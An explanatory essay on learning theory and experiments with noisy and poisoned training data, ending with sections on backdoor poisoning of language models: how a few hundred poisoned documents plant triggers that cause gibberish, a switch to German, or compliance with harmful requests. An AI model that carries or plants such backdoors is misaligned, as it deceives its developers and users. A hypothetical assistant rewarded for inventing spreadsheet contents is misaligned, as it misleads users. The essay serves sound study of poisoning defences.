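Theorists usually judge a learner by a criterion Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule whose error on new inputs is at most *e*. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The customs service wants to be 98% sure that training produces a rule that is right at least 80% of the time, so δ is 0.02 and *e* is 0.2.

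With clean data and a finite list of M candidate rules, the official can pick any rule that fits every example. A rule with error above *e* fits all *m* examples with probability below (1 − *e*)^m, so (1/*e*) ln(M/δ) examples are enough. With a million candidate rules, that is 89 travellers. A single wrong label can make this method fail, because the true rule no longer fits every example and perhaps no rule does.

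Angluin and Laird's remedy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. As in the physicists' models, flipping each label with probability η multiplies the differences between rules' average disagreement rates by 1 − 2η. The true rule's average disagreement rate is therefore at least (1 − 2η)*e* lower than that of any rule with error above *e*. Distinguishing two frequencies that differ by *s* takes on the order of 1/*s*² observations, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². A standard bound on chance deviations shows that 2 ln(2M/δ)/[(1 − 2η)²*e*²] examples suffice.

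| Labels flipped | Multiple of the clean requirement | Examples that suffice for the official |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 920 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 960 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1,440 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 2,560 |
| 40% | 25 | 23,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 2.3 million |

The first row exceeds 89 because this formula is conservative when there is little noise. As η approaches 50%, the counting bound for noisy labels grows at the same rate as the formula, so no other method could avoid the increase. Learning remains possible at any η below 50%, and the official doesn't need to know η in advance. Like the counting bound, the theorem assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover inspectors who systematically miss one kind of hidden compartment.

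### A cliff in computing time

Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples can take far too long, even when the data contain enough information to identify it. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of *n* bits, and a hidden subset of the positions defines the rule. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman describe in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* how Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, recovers the hidden subset from clean examples. For 1,000 bits, it needs 1,000 independent equations. If 1% of labels are wrong, the chance that all 1,000 equations are clean is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. One wrong equation is enough to produce the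 wrong subset. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a single bad label can reduce accuracy on new inputs from 100% to 50%.

At this size, a learner could still succeed by repetition. It would solve a fresh batch of equations, test the answer on further examples, and try again if about half of them disagreed. This would take about 23,000 attempts on average, which a computer can manage. But at a constant error rate, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of bits. With 10,000 bits, the chance that a batch contains no errors is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

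Blum and colleagues trace the problem to adding labels together. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of *s* labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. At 1% noise, a sum of ten labels is right 91% of the time, a sum of a hundred 57% of the time, and a sum of a thousand barely more than half the time. Their algorithm keeps the sums short by collecting far more examples than it strictly needs, grouping those that match on a block of positions, and adding them in pairs so that the block cancels. It runs in 2^O(n/log n) time, which is faster than checking all 2^n subsets but still impractical for long strings.

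Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that researchers widely expect the problem to be hard even at a noise rate of about 1/√n for n bits, or 3% for a thousand bits and 0.1% for a million. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) proves that the problem is hard at similarly low rates if certain assumptions about decoding error-correcting codes hold.

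Beliefs of this kind can be wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that every algorithm for certain logic problems needs exponential time in the worst case. The refutation doesn't settle how hard noisy parity is, and Blum and colleagues had already found a slightly faster than exponential method for that problem. The practical effect may also be small. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm for the same result amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

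The cliff affects methods that chain exact steps together and treat every label as certain. Many learners avoid it by using only averages over large numbers of examples. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) studies learners of this type. Suppose 90% of messages containing the word "refund" are complaints, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. About 82% of those messages will then be labelled as complaints, and anyone who knows the flip rate can calculate the original 90% from that figure. The noise makes the average less informative, but more data can compensate.

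But such learners can't learn long parity rules even from clean data. The parity of any wrong subset of bits matches the labels half the time, so averages over the data don't show which guesses are closer to correct. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, describes the same limitation for gradient-based training, the kind used to produce language models. Noisy parity is therefore a poor model for how a language model would fail, because this training wouldn't learn the rule even without the noise.

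### Malicious errors

In 1985 Valiant introduced a harsher model, in which each example is bad with probability ε and an adversary chooses both its input and its label. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of inputs and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below *e* only if

ε < *e*/(1 + *e*).

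This holds for almost any family of rules, no matter how much data or computing time the learner has.

Their proof uses two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In a simplified version, a company wants a model to mark invoices "pay" or "hold". A tenth of the invoices are in foreign currency. The company's policy is to pay these in the first situation and to hold them in the second. The two policies agree about all other invoices.

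The training set has 1,100 examples. In the first situation, 1,000 are genuine, including 100 foreign invoices marked "pay", and the adversary adds 100 foreign invoices marked "hold". In the second, the 100 genuine foreign invoices are marked "hold" and the adversary's 100 are marked "pay". The two training sets are identical, so however the model treats foreign invoices, it will be wrong about a tenth of all invoices in one of the two situations. The adversary's share of the training set is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, which is *e*/(1 + *e*) for an error rate *e* of 10%.

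Rearranging the formula shows that an adversary can force an error of ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% if 1% of the data are bad and 25% if 20% are bad. With 20% random flips, by contrast, enough data could bring the error as close to zero as the developer liked. Kearns and Li also show that, for a finite family of rules, nearly minimising disagreements keeps the error below *e* whenever ε is below *e*/4. With 1% bad data, the best guaranteed error is therefore between 1% and 4%, and it shrinks in proportion to the bad share. A threshold appears only when a developer fixes a required accuracy. For example, 99.9% accuracy requires a bad share below about 0.1%.

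Learners that see only positive examples tolerate much less corrupted data. Suppose the rule is a checklist, so that an item qualifies only if it has every feature in some unknown set. With *n* possible features, Kearns and Li put the tolerable malicious share below *e*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.1% for 100 features and *e* = 10%. Random mislabelling also becomes a serious problem. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise rate, the *e*/(1 + *e*) bound applies even to random label errors, because without negative examples the learner cannot tell a rare genuine member of the category from a mislabelled outsider.

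### Means, medians and the breakdown point

A classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%, but the error in an estimate of a quantity has no upper limit. Suppose 99 people measure a table, and every honest answer is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. One false answer of a million metres moves the mean by about 10,000 metres. The median, the middle value in the sorted list, stays between 1.9 and 2.1 metres even if 49 of the 99 answers are false, but 50 false answers can move it to any value.

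In robust statistics, an estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. It is practically zero for the mean and one half for the median. No method that treats all the values alike can have a breakdown point above one half, because if half the values are bad, they could be an exact copy of the good ones shifted by a million metres, and nothing in the data would show which half was good.

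The median's error also grows before the share of false values reaches this cliff. If 20% of the values are false and very high, the median falls at the 62.5th percentile of the correct values. At 40% it falls at the 83rd percentile, and at 49% at the 98th. If the correct values are normally distributed, these errors are 0.3, 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations.

Each step of ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters using the average of the examples' gradients, where an example's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that in linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest prediction methods, an attacker can make any chosen model optimal on the training data by adding one example. The added example's gradient exactly cancels the combined gradient of the honest data at that model. The example may have to be extreme,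 so limits on inputs, such as a maximum brightness for pixels, can block the attack.

### More parameters, fewer poisons

A developer can instead combine the gradients by a robust method. One option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Another is to clip long gradients before averaging them. If honest examples outnumber poisoned ones, neither method lets the attacker push an update arbitrarily far. Hoang proves that the attacker can nevertheless control the final model if it has enough parameters. With H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters, the condition is

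D ≥ 169H²/P², or equivalently P/H ≥ 13/√D.

In a model with 10,000 parameters, the attacker needs 13 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The number falls to 1.3 for a model with a million parameters and 0.13 for one with a hundred million.

This is because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In D dimensions, a clean example's gradient has only about 1/√D of its length in the direction that would improve the model, while an attacker can align every poisoned example's gradient with one chosen direction. In a million dimensions, each poisoned example can offset roughly a thousand clean ones.

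For linear regression with the geometric median, the attacker simply takes ordinary-looking inputs and gives each one the label that the target model would assign, so the false labels are systematic errors. Hoang suggests that attackers who can only flip labels do √D times less harm per example. But the regression attack requires only false labels, provided they can be any number.

The theorem assumes that honest inputs point in all directions equally, and it requires H to be at least 6,272 D ln D. Hoang's example of a model with 1.7 million parameters and 1% poison therefore needs about 150 billion honest examples for this version of the proof. The theorem also shows only that training would stop at the attacker's model if it got there. In noise-free linear regression with the geometric median, training would also stop at the true model, because the honest majority fits it exactly and has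 zero gradient there, so where training ends could depend on where it starts. Hoang's title is a fair warning about large models, but the formula can't give a safe size for a language model.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a given question accurately. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that no defence can then tolerate more than about N/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor. With a million training examples, the limit would be on the order of 20,000 poisoned examples for a question that takes 50 examples to learn, and 1,000 for one that takes 1,000. At a poisoned share of 1/*n*, a random batch of *n* examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot rely on getting a clean batch.

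A more careful argument resembles the invoice example. Suppose two possible truths would produce different data only once in every thousand examples. A learner needs on the order of a thousand clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by altering one example in a thousand. How rarely the two truths differ therefore determines both how much clean data the learner needs and how much corruption is enough to mislead it.

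Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the first, a learner memorises unrelated facts. If a million examples cover 10,000 facts equally, each fact appears about 100 times, and an adversary can spoil any one of them by adding about 100 contradictions, or 0.01% of the dataset. The other 9,999 facts are unharmed. In the second setting, the learner matches known clusters to labels, and in the third, it classifies points scattered around unknown centres. The adversary in all this work knows the distribution of clean data and can delete examples as well as add them.

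Existing defences come within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example falls into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. Suppose a million examples are split among 1,000 models, and 900 of the models give the right answer while 100 agree on a wrong one. An attacker would need at least 400 poisoned examples to change 400 votes and force a tie.

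If the conjecture is right, being able to learn from less data also improves resistance to poisoning. Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by training on altered copies of each image, which let them divide the data into smaller parts and so get more votes. The number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled for a set of everyday photographs and more than tripled for traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

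In later experiments on language models, about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor whatever the dataset's size. This seems to conflict with a limit on corrupted examples that grows with the dataset. A likely explanation is that the clean documents never contained the trigger, so adding more of them enlarges the dataset but provides no evidence about how to respond to the trigger.

### Ordinary errors in language models

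These limits on malicious errors describe the most harm someone could do by corrupting a given share of the data. A tired annotator doesn't know the model's internal state or search for the most damaging inputs. A developer who finds that 1% of labels are wrong therefore can't conclude from Kearns and Li's bound that the model will be wrong 1% of the time. The model might do much better if the mistakes are scattered.

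Mistakes concentrated on one kind of input can have the same effect as an attack, though. Suppose 1% of the examples show an assistant failing to open a spreadsheet, and half of these reward it for inventing the contents because of a misread guideline. Only 0.5% of the dataset is wrong, but the evidence about spreadsheets is evenly split. No training method can recover the intended behaviour from the spreadsheet examples alone. A language model might still infer it from how the assistant handles other files, or from what it learned in pretraining. The theorems don't account for such knowledge, because they require the learner to succeed for every rule in the family, including one that treats spreadsheets differently for no apparent reason.

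Pretraining should also reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a new behaviour. If the lethal dose conjecture is right, the best possible defence could then tolerate a larger share of bad fine-tuning data. But developers usually train one model on all the data, rather than hundreds of separate models that vote. If that one model can learn the intended behaviour from 50 examples, it may also be able to learn an unwanted exception from 50.

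## Experiments with random and systematic errors in training data

Neural networks tolerate far more wrong labels than the worst-case theorems guarantee, provided nobody chooses the errors to do harm. Random mistakes usually lower accuracy gradually, even when they outnumber the correct labels. Mistakes that repeat the same wrong answer do more damage, especially once that answer is as common as the right one. Experimenters have also found abrupt changes when they varied factors other than the share of errors, such as how much of the text contains the facts a model should learn.

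### Image classifiers with mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest ratio about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. At that ratio, a convolutional network, a type suited to images, still classified 91% of new digits correctly. A perceptron classified 40% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The convolutional network's accuracy fell gradually as the ratio rose, while the perceptron's fell quickly.

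With 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, an image of a seven carries the label "7" 10.9% of the time and each wrong label 9.9% of the time. The random labels push the network towards every digit equally, so their effects nearly cancel, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. Rolnick and colleagues worked out that if training averages over unlimited examples, random labels weaken the training signal without changing its direction. When they simulated this case, accuracy didn't fall.

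With finite data, the cancellation is imperfect. At ten random labels per true one, the network needed about 2,000 true labels to reach 90% accuracy, and at fifty it needed about 10,000. A rough calculation predicts this growth. With *a* random labels per true one, the correct label's share of all labels exceeds each wrong label's share by 1/(1 + *a*). The number of examples needed to detect a difference is proportional to its inverse square, as in Angluin and Laird's formula, so the whole dataset must grow as (1 + *a*)² and the number of true labels as 1 + *a*. Going from ten to fifty random labels per true one multiplies the number of true labels needed by 4.6, close to the observed factor of five. Accuracy rose steeply around the required number of true labels and then levelled off, so a small increase in noise could cause a sharp drop if clean data were barely sufficient, as with the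 counting bound.

Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any right ones, and found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining incorrect ones. The numbers above therefore don't mean that a developer could spoil 89% of an existing dataset with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped about half as much when the extra images came from a different collection of photographs, and images of pure static did no noticeable harm at any ratio.

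The team also made the errors more systematic by increasingly skewing the noise towards one wrong digit, with twenty noisy labels for each true one. Accuracy barely changed until that digit was almost as common as the right one, then fell. The threshold is the same in the example of the question with 101 copies, where the top answer changes once the most common wrong answer overtakes the correct one.

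### What memorising wrong labels costs

A large network can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) uses Mallinar and colleagues' classification of how this affects performance on new inputs. Overfitting is benign if the network still performs as well as possible, catastrophic if it does little better than guessing, and tempered if it falls in between.

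Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting differ in how error on clean test data changes with ε, the share of yes-or-no training labels that are flipped. In benign overfitting, the error stays at zero as ε increases. In tempered overfitting, it rises gradually. In catastrophic overfitting, it jumps as soon as ε is above zero, because even a tiny share of flipped labels ruins the result, just as one wrong equation does when a learner solves for a parity rule by elimination.

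A learner that copies the label of the most similar training example shows how the slope arises. If similar inputs have the same true answer, the learner is wrong exactly when the copied label was flipped, so its error rate against the true answers is about ε. It disagrees with new labels that are also flipped at rate ε about 2ε(1 − ε) of the time, because the two labels differ only when exactly one of them was flipped. At ε = 10%, that is 18%.

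Harel and colleagues prove that deep networks with binary weights reach about the same figure under random label flips. Their theorem covers both the smallest network that fits all the labels and a network picked at random from those that fit. Memorising which of N labels are wrong takes about N·H(ε) weights, where ε is the share of wrong labels and H is the binary entropy, so there are about 2^(N·H(ε)) networks to consider. A network that would disagree with a share L of similarly flawed labels on new data fits all N training labels by luck with probability (1 − L)^N. The expected number of such networks falls towards zero as N grows if L exceeds 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), which is 28% when ε is 10%. This weaker limit holds even if the flips depend on the input.

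The theorem requires many examples relative to the number of input bits, but few enough that the same input rarely appears twice. Nobody selects practical networks in either of the two ways the theorem covers. Still, Harel and colleagues note that in Mallinar's experiments on trained networks, error also rose roughly linearly with label noise.

### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Modular arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because a network has either learned the rule or not. Numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3 when the count restarts at 97. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on half of all such sums and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers. A two-layer network showed benign overfitting, reproducing almost all the training answers, including the wrong ones, while also getting nearly every new sum right.

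The network stored the rule and the memorised errors in different neurons. In the neurons responsible for the rule, the weights rose and fell in regular waves across the numbers 0 to 96, which lets a network add numbers the way one adds angles. Deleting the neurons with the least regular weights removed the memorised errors but did not affect the network's answers to new sums.

With enough weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the network gave the true answer even to training sums whose labels were wrong. It first memorised every label. Later in training, with the share of wrong labels unchanged, its accuracy on the training labels fell suddenly from 100% to about 65% as it stopped reproducing the wrong ones.

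Doshi and colleagues also varied the share of errors from 0 to 90% and mapped the results. With heavy corruption or few examples, the network memorised its training set and did no better than chance on new sums. It tolerated more corruption when it had more data. They call the regions of the map phases, but drew the boundaries at fixed accuracy levels, such as 90%, and used a single network width for the main maps. The maps therefore show where learning fails, but not whether the change becomes sharper in larger networks.

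A network can also fail on new sums even though it has learned the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with 80% wrong labels, then kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. The stripped-down network answered new sums almost perfectly. The discarded parts of the weights mostly reproduced the memorised errors, which had outweighed the rule in the original network's answers. Like the physicists' overlap R, the waves in this toy task measure how well the network has learned the rule, separately from what it outputs. But finding them required knowing what the rule would look like inside the network. A more general method for separating the useful neurons recovered less.

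Liu and Lu found that error on new sums rose as networks approached the size needed to fit all the labels, then fell as networks grew further, a pattern called double descent. They also found that networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones at the start of training. Developers sometimes stop training early because they assume networks learn the rule first and the errors later. When each update used the whole dataset, that assumption failed both here and in a test on handwritten digits.

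### Random and consistent falsehoods in language models

The wrong sums in these experiments were random. Krestnikov's larger language models modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but usually not over errors that followed a single false rule. Krestnikov also trained an 86-million-parameter model on one, two or four random wrong solutions for each correct one to test the effect of the share of errors.

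| Wrong solutions per right one | Right solutions in the data | Probability on the right solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

The last column compares the right solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. The probability declines gradually, and more slowly than the share of right solutions. Differences in length between solutions explain part of the model's advantage over copying the frequencies, but an advantage of 7 to 11 points remained when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

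When one false rule produced all the errors, the model usually ranked solutions from the more common rule higher. When false solutions made up 60% of the data, the model ranked the false solution above the true one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The rankings changed more steeply with the share of errors than they did for random errors, and the change was centred on the point where the two rules are equally common. There are too few data points to show whether the change would become abrupt in a larger system.

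The difference also appeared when models wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 53% of test problems, against 36% for models trained on one false rule, although both training sets had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Some of this gap comes from the top-answer effect, because random errors rarely produce the same wrong answer. Models also showed no resistance to consistent errors in a test on Wikipedia paragraphs. The altered copies replaced names consistently, for example changing every mention of France to Japan and every Paris to Tokyo. Models ranked the true paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

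One possible explanation is that a false rule takes less capacity to store than a list of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov tested this by increasing the number of constants that the false rule had to store from 1 to 64. If storage size were decisive, the share of probability the model assigned to the correct solution should have risen as the rule grew. Instead, the share fell from 56% to 51%. Krestnikov had argued for the storage explanation but withdrew the claim after this test and another failed to support it.

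Whether the model could predict which false answer would appear mattered more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right solution received 54% to 57% of the probability when the errors were random, about 50% when they followed one rule, and 43% to 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared. Even in the last case, the right solution was more likely than the particular false one in the data, and its low share may reflect a general loss of confidence, so the result doesn't show that models prefer a predictable falsehood to the truth. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that training doesn't filter out errors that follow a learnable pattern. Annotators who all misread a guideline in the same way would produce such errors.

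### A threshold for storing facts

Storage matters when different kinds of text compete for a model's capacity. Gu and colleagues found that their models recalled almost no biographies until biographies made up a critical share of the training text, and they derive this threshold from the competition for capacity.

Suppose biographies make up a share *r* of the text, and each fact accounts for a share *p* of the biographies. Each bit of capacity used to store facts lowers the model's average loss by *rp*. Each bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − *r*)*g*, where *g* is the rate at which loss on web text falls as capacity increases. A model that uses its capacity as well as possible stores no facts until *rp* exceeds (1 − *r*)*g*. If all the facts are equally common, they become worth storing at nearly the same point, so recall rises steeply from zero. Without web text, nothing competes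 with the facts for capacity, so recall grows in proportion to capacity.

Larger models have a smaller *g* because they have already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so they should store rarer facts. Gu and colleagues predicted that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would be inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.28, and they measured an exponent of 1.15. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer.

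The theory also implies that throwing away some of the biographies can improve recall if their total share of the text stays the same, because each remaining one then appears more often. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Recall rose to about 40% when Gu and colleagues kept 56% of them, but was near zero when they kept 62.5%. The continuous loss showed these jumps too, so the scoring rule didn't create them.

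In ordinary text some facts are much more common than others, so the model would pass their thresholds at different points and overall recall might rise smoothly. False statements should have thresholds too, so a small model may fail to memorise a rare error that a larger model trained on the same text memorises. Gu and colleagues didn't test errors, but they warn that trials on small models may be a poor guide to how a dataset will affect larger ones.

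### Learning a case from indirect evidence

A dataset can also fail to specify the intended behaviour by leaving cases out. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, to predict a cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell's next value was 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contained an odd number of ones. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid one of them by never scoring the model's predictions for it. The only evidence about the hidden pattern came from later steps, where a wrong prediction for it led to errors in cells that were scored.

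Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the visible patterns reached about 85%, then rose sharply. It started below the 50% expected from guessing because changing any one cell reverses the answer, so the visible patterns most similar to the hidden one all had the opposite answer. Gray suggests that until the model predicts the visible patterns well, its other mistakes obscure the errors that come from the hidden one.

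This jump occurred as training progressed on data with only correct labels, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that a model can tolerate 15% bad labels. Label errors might delay or prevent the jump by keeping accuracy on the visible cases low, but Gray didn't test that.

Gray varied how much of a rule was hidden. For one rule with 32 patterns, accuracy dropped sharply when the hidden share rose from 44% to 50%. For another rule of the same size, whose patterns constrained each other more, accuracy was still 97% with 75% hidden. The threshold evidently depends on how much the visible cases reveal about the others. Chance also affected the results. With the odd-number rule, 8 of 80 short training runs learned the hidden pattern, and when Gray trained for longer on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

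### The Tolerance Principle

The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a limit on how many exceptions a rule can have for children to learn it, such as the rule of adding "-ed" to form the English past tense. According to his Tolerance Principle, children extend a rule that could apply to N words only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions. If there are more, they learn no general rule and memorise the words one by one.

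| Words the rule could cover | Exceptions tolerated | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 145 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 11% |

As the vocabulary grows, the threshold allows more exceptions in total, but they make up a smaller proportion of the words. Each distinct word counts once, no matter how often it is heard.

*Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) describes the principle as a conjecture that children choose whichever arrangement lets them find a word's form faster. A rough derivation assumes that a child who memorises everything searches a list of N words, starting with the most common. In natural language, the second most common word is typically about half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With these frequencies, the average search takes about N/ln N steps. A child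 with a rule checks the *e* exceptions first and applies the rule if none matches, so a regular word takes about *e* steps. The rule saves time only if *e* is below N/ln N.

*The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) explains that when a rule fails for a set of words, a learner can apply the principle again to a narrower set and find a rule that holds there. An assistant that learned one behaviour for spreadsheets and another for other files would have divided its cases in a similar way.

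The most direct evidence comes from Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*. They played Russian sentences to 48 fourteen-month-olds who weren't learning Russian. Most sentences came with a second version in which two words were swapped, but the exceptions did not. With 16 examples, the Tolerance Principle allows 5.77 exceptions. Infants who heard five exceptions recognised the pattern in new sentences, judging by how long they looked at a screen, while infants who heard six did not. Across this and earlier experiments, Shi and Emond found similar success with 0%, 20% and 31% exceptions and no learning with 37.5% or 50%.

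That looks like a jump, and it rules out the idea that infants generalise any pattern that most of the examples follow. But with so few infants in each group, it's hard to tell a jump from a steep slope. Adults behave differently. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught 100 adults an invented language with two plural endings. Some of them learned one ending on eight nouns and the other on four. The principle allows 4.8 exceptions for twelve nouns, so it predicts that the more common ending becomes the rule. The adults instead used both endings on new nouns, roughly in proportion to how often they had heard each, with a slight preference for the ending they had heard on more of the rarer nouns. This is evidence against the principle as a universal law of learning, but children may still follow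 it.

Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested the principle on a language model in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*. They trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a small model designed to learn from child-sized amounts of text. The training sentences contained three invented words followed by the same words in a new order. Regular sentences swapped the first two words and exceptions swapped the last two. As the share of exceptions grew, accuracy on new words declined gradually, with no significant drop at the predicted threshold. The models often did well with more exceptions than the principle allows, but they needed thousands of sentences, while infants needed about ten. Repetition also helped the models, contrary to the principle.

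This first test measured only whether the model preferred the regular order to one it had never seen, so a model could pass while treating the exceptions as equally normal. In a second test, which avoided this problem, Friedman and colleagues trained models on strings of ones and zeros, most of which began with 1, and checked whether they preferred new strings that began with 1 to those that began with 0. Accuracy again declined gradually as the share of exceptions grew. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have preferred the string beginning with 1 in every pair until half the training strings were exceptions, so some of the decline may be due to how little training these models had.

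## Poisoning experiments and the number, share and context of harmful examples

Researchers who study label noise mostly scatter errors across all inputs. An attacker can instead attach every bad example to a trigger that never occurs in the clean data. The number of bad examples then tends to matter more than their share of the dataset, and a few hundred have been enough to teach a model simple behaviours at every dataset size tested. In some recent experiments, adding clean data even made the poisoning more effective.

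### The same number at every model size

In earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data, the attacker usually controlled a fixed percentage of the text. Anthropic considers this unrealistic because larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need far more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage. Its researchers, with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

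The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured the backdoor's effect by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

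The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Their share was about twenty times larger for the 600-million-parameter model, at 0.0035%, yet the backdoor was no stronger. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. The team tested only three numbers of documents, so the results show that the attack begins to work somewhere between 100 and 250, but not whether it does so suddenly or gradually.

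Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normal text. They had learned the intended behaviour along with an exception to it, so the result doesn't show that 0.00016% of bad data can stop a model from learning what its developers want.

### The shape of the curve in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where runs need less compute and they could test many more quantities of poisoned examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The result also held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the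 dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The team fitted a formula to the Llama results. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it gives a success rate of

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

For a dataset of 10,000 examples, the formula gives a success rate that rises steeply but smoothly, from about 1% with five poisoned examples to 11% with ten, 55% with twenty and 78% with thirty. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 50% success only from 17 to 20, while their share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. The formula also implies that the steep part of the curve spans the same number of poisoned examples in a dataset of any size. Measured by number, the change is therefore a crossover that does not sharpen into a phase transition as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data about as well.

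A separate experiment used a similar number of poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed it refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals, or 2%, was enough for the attack to succeed on over 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost never on prompts without it. The 90 examples were only 0.4% of the whole dataset, so the poisoned share depends on whether it is measured against the refusals or all the training examples.

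The number of harmful examples needed also depends on training settings, so a developer could change it without altering the data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Batches, order and later clean training

Models train on batches of examples and update their parameters once per batch. To study how the arrangement of poisoned examples in these batches matters, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining on different mixtures of data. Poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the backdoor again made the model switch to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

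The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each affected batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. They expect this to matter little in practice, because an attacker's documents would rarely end up in the same batch.

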